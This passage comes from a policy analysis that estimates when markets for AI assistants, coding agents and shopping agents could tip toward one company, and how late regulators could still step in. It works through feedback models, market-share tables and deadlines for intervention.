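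ICLE also thinks it is too early to assume that AI will follow the path of earlier platforms. It cites weak network effects, continuing investment in new companies and ChatGPT's shrinking share of chatbot traffic, which fell from about 86% in the year ending March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large even though Google and Meta had far more users and data.

This is good evidence that consumer assistants had not locked in, but weaker evidence that distribution doesn't matter. ICLE doubted that putting Meta AI into WhatsApp would harm competition, because the assistant had under 1% of the market in January 2026. By August, Meta AI was the second-largest chatbot app in the United States. These are different measures, and WhatsApp may not explain the rise, but the small share was a poor reason to dismiss the risk. ICLE's evidence also comes mostly from chatbots,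 which can succeed without the access to other apps that an agent needs.

For temporary measures like the Commission's WhatsApp order, the case for acting early is stronger than the case for waiting. The Commission can cancel the order in a day, and it expires anyway. If rival assistants shut down because they can't reach users, cancelling Meta's policy later won't bring them back. ICLE describes acting too late and acting too early as symmetrical risks, but that is true only if both mistakes are about equally hard to correct.

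The same reasoning counts against breaking up companies now. Separating Android from Google would take years and would be hard to reverse if agents turned out to compete well without the separation. The Open Markets Institute is right that conduct rules need constant policing, but that burden is acceptable while it is unclear which markets will tip.

Merger control is the exception, because it is a structural measure that is much easier to apply before a deal than after it. Blocking Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 would have kept the two companies separate. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor raises the same issue for coding agents. Reviewing a deal beforehand takes months, while undoing this one could take as long as the FTC's failed case against Meta.

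## Estimated timelines for AI agents, set against the time governments need

Shopping agents could tip towards one company as early as November 2027, though the early 2030s look more likely if the tipping has to come from bargaining with shops. Consumer assistants have too few new users left to tip through growth alone. These dates, and all others below without a named source, are calculated from stated assumptions and are not predictions.

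### What others have forecast

The best-known warnings, from Agranat and Gal and from France's Autorité de la concurrence, give no dates. The Autorité thinks change could be rapid because established companies already have the users and services they need.

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four ways the market for AI models could develop, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one.

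| | Competitive models are cheap to build | Competitive models are expensive to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many companies catch up, and profits move to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: a few rich companies sell nearly identical models, and profits go to infrastructure |
| **Models stay different** | Specialized Frontiers: companies with their own data lead in separate fields | Big AI: each generation costs more, and only the largest companies keep up |

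Gahntz gives no timetable for these four end states. Gahntz finds a risk of concentration in all of them, though in different parts of the industry, and expects suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in each. Only one of them, Big AI, would justify what investors now pay for the leading AI companies.

The scenarios are about models, but they also matter for agents. If models are interchangeable, an agent can't win by having a better model, so defaults, stored memory and buying power matter more. Specialized Frontiers is the scenario most likely to let many agents survive. In Big AI, one company could win simply because nobody else can match its model. O'Reilly similarly contrasts a winner-takes-all race for advanced AI with a "normal technology" path, on which winners emerge slowly.

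### The inputs

One way to estimate when a market will lock in is to count the doublings it needs before one product has 80% of it, then multiply by the time each doubling takes. The feedback strength γ is 1.2 in the weak case, 1.5 in the medium case and 2 in the strong case. For comparison, the estimate for video recorders was 1.8, or 1.2 to 1.5 after allowing for VHS's other advantages.

| Market | Starting shares | Time to double | Doublings left |
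| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer assistants | ChatGPT 46%, Gemini 28%, Claude 10%, five others 3% each | 24 months | 1.3 |
| Workplace and coding agents | 55:45 (assumed) | 12 months | 3.3 (assumed) |
| Shopping agents | Muse 53%, Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18%, three others 10% | 7 months | 9 |
| Shopping protocols | 55:45 (assumed) | 7 months | 9 |

**Consumer assistants.** ChatGPT's growth has slowed sharply. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, doubling every seven months. ChatGPT had just over 1.2 billion in December 2026, a pace of one doubling every two years. The table assumes that 2 billion people now use some assistant and that 5 billion eventually will.

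**Workplace and coding agents.** There is no good public count of these agents, so the table uses the growth in paying ChatGPT users instead. In February, ChatGPT had over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports over 100 million paying users in December, so the total doubled in roughly a year. The 3.3 doublings assume that one in ten eventual users has already adopted an agent.

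**Shopping agents.** The starting shares come from Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts orders that agents placed with the merchants Forter protects from fraud. In the last week of November, Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026, placed 53% of these orders.

Agents still buy very little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe handled $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a smaller share, one order in 6,150. Growing from one in 2,000 to a quarter of all sales takes nine doublings. A quarter is a reasonable ceiling for now, because only 23% of adults trust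 AI to handle their transactions (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

Estimates of growth disagree widely:

| Measure | Growth | Implied time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' orders, Forter, September to November 2026 | 16-fold | 3 weeks |
| Agents' orders, Forter, since the 2025 peak season | 197-fold | 7 weeks |
| Sales through AI agents, Shopify, since last Black Friday | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
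| Chatbots' share of visits to French shops, forecast to 2030 | 5-fold | 21 months |

The Shopify figure comes from *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026), which notes that nobody has published the sales in dollars. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports even faster growth than Forter does, but only for a single month that included the year's biggest sales.

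Forter's pace of one doubling every seven weeks can't last long, since agents would then make a quarter of all online purchases by early 2028. A doubling every seven months is a more cautious assumption, though Shopify may be counting some sales that an agent only recommended.

**Shopping protocols.** The table assumes that protocols grow as fast as shopping agents, but they may matter less than they did in the summer. Forter found that the share of agents' orders using a protocol fell from 85% in early September to 20% in late November, because Muse and Grok fill in a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would. Among orders that did use a protocol, about nine-tenths used OpenAI's and one-tenth used Google's. OpenAI's share is already above 80%, but merchants can still support both protocols.

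### When one product would reach 80%

| Market | Weak feedback | Medium feedback | Strong feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer assistants | Needs 7.8 doublings: never | Needs 3.5: never | Needs 2.1: never |
| Workplace and coding agents | Needs 14.3: never | Needs 5.9: never | Needs 3.2: February 2030 |
| Shopping agents | Needs 5.5: early 2030 | Needs 2.5: May 2028 | Needs 1.6: November 2027 |
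| Shopping protocols | Needs 14.3: never | Needs 5.9: May 2030 | Needs 3.2: October 2028 |

"Never" means that the market runs out of new adopters first. Half the cells are marked "Never", but that doesn't mean this outcome has a 50% chance, because the three feedback strengths aren't equally likely in every market.

#### Shopping agents, step by step

In the medium case for shopping agents, γ is 1.5. Muse's 53% share raised to that power is 386, and the other five agents' shares, each raised to the same power, add up to 180. Muse therefore wins 68% of new orders (386 out of 566).

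Muse's total share rises as those orders accumulate. It reaches 70% when the market is 2.9 times its present size and 80% when it is 5.7 times. Growing 5.7-fold takes 2.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is just under 18 months from the start of December 2026, so Muse reaches 80% in May 2028.

This date depends heavily on the growth rate. Muse reaches that point in spring 2027 if orders keep doubling every seven weeks, but not until spring 2031 if they double every 21 months.

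The date also depends on how divided Muse's rivals are. If the other five agents were a single product with 47%, Muse would need 7.4 doublings instead of 2.5, and would reach 80% in March 2031. Interoperability could have some of the same effect without a merger. If connecting to one small agent automatically connected a merchant to all of them, the merchant could treat them as one network.

There are two good reasons to think May 2028 is too early. Muse grew from almost nothing to 53% within about ten weeks, so another newcomer could presumably take share from Muse just as quickly. Shoppers also choose again with each order, but the model treats adopters as permanent.

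The other problem is that agents will have too little bargaining power. When the market is 5.7 times its present size, agents will still make less than 0.3% of online purchases. An agent with 80% of that market would bring in, on average, less than 0.24% of a retailer's online sales, which gives the retailer no reason to offer it a discount. Agranat and Gal's loop can't operate at that scale, so any feedback would have to come from usage data, default placement or merchants' technical support for the largest agent.

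If the loop instead starts when agents make 5% of purchases, it will start in October 2030, after 6.6 doublings. If Muse or another agent then has a lead like Muse's today, strong feedback would take it to 80% in September 2031. Medium feedback would narrowly fail to take it that far, because agents would first reach the ceiling of a quarter of all sales. This later start seems more realistic, and it makes shopping agents a much less urgent problem than their growth suggests.

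### What past contests imply

The eight earlier contests that produced a winner lasted 1.5 to 11 years, with a median of 4.5 years. Applying those durations to AI agents requires only a start date, which is the date by which two comparable rivals were available.

| Market | Start | After 1.5 years | After 4.5 years | After 11 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer assistants | March 2023 | September 2024 | September 2027 | March 2034 |
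| Workplace and coding agents | May 2025 | November 2026 | November 2029 | May 2036 |
| Shopping protocols | January 2026 | July 2027 | July 2030 | January 2037 |
| Shopping agents | September 2026 | March 2028 | March 2031 | September 2037 |

The consumer contest starts with Google's release of Bard, now called Gemini, four months after ChatGPT. It has already lasted longer than two of the eight earlier contests. The other six lasted a median of 6.5 years, and a contest of that length would end in September 2029. Counting the three markets that never settled raises the overall median to eight years, which makes the dates in the 4.5-year column three and a half years later.

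For protocols and workplace agents, these medians are close to one of the dates from the growth calculation. This match is mildly reassuring at best, because half the inputs for those two markets are guesses. For shopping agents, the median of March 2031 is closer to the date from the later version of the calculation than to May 2028.

### Consumer assistants have few new users left

By the same growth calculation, if 5 billion people eventually use a consumer assistant and nobody switches, ChatGPT's share would rise from 46% to 52% with weak feedback, 60% with medium feedback and 69% with strong feedback. OpenAI would then be a very large company with one or two serious rivals.

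ChatGPT's actual record is worse than even this. Fortune reports Apptopia figures showing that its share of app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. ChatGPT's share went from almost five times Gemini's to less than twice. If feedback were above 1 and the products equally appealing, that gap would have widened.

The trend has since turned slightly. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports Similarweb figures showing that Gemini's share of web traffic fell from about 27.8% in May to 24.2% in October, when ChatGPT had 55.7%. These figures exclude phone apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android.

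Existing users could still tip this market even if new adopters can't. If a quarter of users reconsider each year and follow the same rule as new adopters, ChatGPT would reach 80% in mid-2029 with strong feedback and in late 2032 with medium feedback.

Competition could also reopen as users delegate more work to AI. Most chatbot use isn't delegation yet, so the market for delegated work is much younger than the market for chatbots. The number of paying users is a rough proxy for its size. ChatGPT has about 100 million, which suggests roughly 200 million across all assistants if its share of paying users is similar to its share of all users. If all 5 billion eventual users come to delegate work, 4.6 doublings remain. At one doubling a year from today's chatbot shares, the leader would reach 80% of the market in January 2029 with strong feedback, or in May 2030 with medium feedback.

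But ChatGPT may not keep its lead when people start delegating work to AI agents. Muse is already well ahead of it in shopping, the only kind of delegated work with published market shares.

### Four changes to the estimate

The medium case for delegated work, with its date of May 2030, is a useful base for testing what else could matter.

**Memory becomes portable.** If users can take their history and permissions with them, more of them will reconsider which agent they use. Suppose the share who do so each year rises from none to a quarter. If they favor the most popular agent, the market tips sooner, in June 2029. But the leader would then have to win back a quarter of its users every year, and a clearly better rival could take them. Portability may therefore make the market tip sooner while preventing lock-in. If it also encourages people to use several agents, feedback could weaken enough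 that the market doesn't tip at all.

**One operating system's default wins.** If half of new users accept Gemini because it is already on their phones, and the rest choose as before, Gemini overtakes ChatGPT in mid-2027 and reaches 80% in October 2029. If only a quarter accept it, Gemini takes the lead in early 2028 and reaches 80% in mid-2031, just before new adopters run out.

Built-in products can grow fast. By the companies' own counts, Meta AI took 20 months to reach a billion monthly users and Gemini took about 41, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT took 44 months to reach a billion by the stricter measure of weekly users. But opening an assistant inside WhatsApp once a month is a much smaller commitment than giving it access to a bank account, so half is probably near the top of the plausible range.

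**Agents do the switching.** An agent could compare rival products and move its user's data without the user doing anything. If the average user effectively reconsiders once a year and the agents favour whichever rival has the most users, the market tips in April 2028. If the agents compare prices and results instead, popularity stops mattering, γ falls to 1 or below, and no product reaches 80% unless it is better. This change has the widest range of outcomes of the four, and the outcome depends on what the agents' makers program them to look for.

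**One laboratory gains a lasting lead.** A company whose AI does most of its research might improve its models faster than its rivals can, then use the better models to speed up its research further. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Suppose such a lead begins in January 2028 and makes a company's product three times as attractive to new users as its rivals. If the company already has 46% of users, it reaches 80% in July 2030, even without a network effect. If it starts with 10%, the market would have to double 4.8 times for it to reach 80%. That is more growth than the market would have left, so the company would also have to persuade many existing users to switch.

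The lead would have to last two and a half years even in the quicker case. Rivals have so far matched the best models within months. Automated research might also help the followers, if they can buy or copy the systems that do it. But if the lead did last, the usual remedies, such as portable memory and choice screens, would achieve little, because they don't help a rival whose product is much worse.

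### If no market tips

Quite possibly, none of this will happen. Three of the eleven earlier contests never settled, and recent news about AI agents includes a lot of evidence that feedback is weak.

The News in Data cites estimates that monthly users of Claude's mobile app rose from 9 million to 157 million in the year to August 2026, so a small product can still grow quickly alongside much larger ones. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached 1 billion users later than planned because of competition. Many businesses and developers were turning to cheaper models, including open ones from China, and OpenAI cut the price of its low-cost model Luna by 80% within a month of releasing it. OpenAI would have had less need to cut the price if its lead were reinforcing itself.

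Delegation to AI agents may also stay limited. Landymore quotes a marketing director who says shopping is "not really a problem to be solved", because many people enjoy it. Stripe's head of economic research was more hopeful and noted that the technology was only three months old.

In this scenario there is no deadline, and early action has drawbacks without preventing any lock-in. That favours measures worth having anyway. Gahntz lists several that work in most of the four scenarios, including interoperability requirements, cheaper switching between cloud services, and public purchasing that supports alternatives.

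### The latest useful starting dates

The last useful day to start an intervention is the date the market tips minus the time the intervention takes. Recent European cases suggest two realistic delays, six months (as for the WhatsApp order) and 18 months (as for most of the Android features).

In the medium case for shopping agents, Muse reaches 80% in May 2028. To finish by then, an order that takes six months would have to start by November 2027. A rule that takes 18 months would have had to start by November 2026, which has just passed. The table gives the latest start dates for the other scenarios.

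| Scenario | One product reaches 80% | Last start for a 6-month order | Last start for an 18-month rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping agents, strong feedback | November 2027 | May 2027 | May 2026 |
| Shopping agents, medium feedback | May 2028 | November 2027 | November 2026 |
| Shopping agents, strong feedback that starts at 5% of purchases | September 2031 | March 2031 | March 2030 |
| Shopping protocols, medium feedback | May 2030 | November 2029 | November 2028 |
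| Workplace and coding agents, strong feedback | February 2030 | August 2029 | August 2028 |
| Delegated work, medium feedback | May 2030 | November 2029 | November 2028 |
| Delegated work, portable memory | June 2029 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| Delegated work, half of new users accept one default | October 2029 | April 2029 | April 2028 |
| Delegated work, agents switch and follow the crowd | April 2028 | October 2027 | October 2026 |
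| Delegated work, lasting capability lead | July 2030 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| No market tips | Never | No deadline | No deadline |

A full competition case takes a median of 5.3 years from complaint to remedy, which is too slow in every row. Even in the slowest scenario, the case would have had to start in May 2026.

These are the latest possible starting dates. Starting earlier makes more sense, because rivals need less help at 70:30 than at 80:20. In the worked case, Muse reaches 70% in October 2027, seven months before it reaches 80%. An order meant to work at 70% would have to start by April 2027.

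The six-month column also makes governments look better able to intervene than they are, because an interim order requires an apparent breach of the law. If Muse grew only because people liked it, the European Commission would have no conduct to suspend. It might have grounds for an order if Meta used WhatsApp or Instagram to keep rival shopping agents away from customers.

Agranat and Gal suggest a more direct measure, stopping any single agent from gathering too much buying or selling power, but they accept that this would be hard to enforce. It would probably need a new law, but governments would also have more time for it than for the other measures. If bargaining power starts to matter in October 2030, legislators could begin an 18-month process as late as April 2029.

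Memory portability has less room for delay than the table implies, because banks, pharmacies and agent makers all have to take part. Mobile number portability in the United States took seven years from the order to the first transfers. If memory portability took as long, governments would have had to order it by May 2023 for it to work by May 2030.
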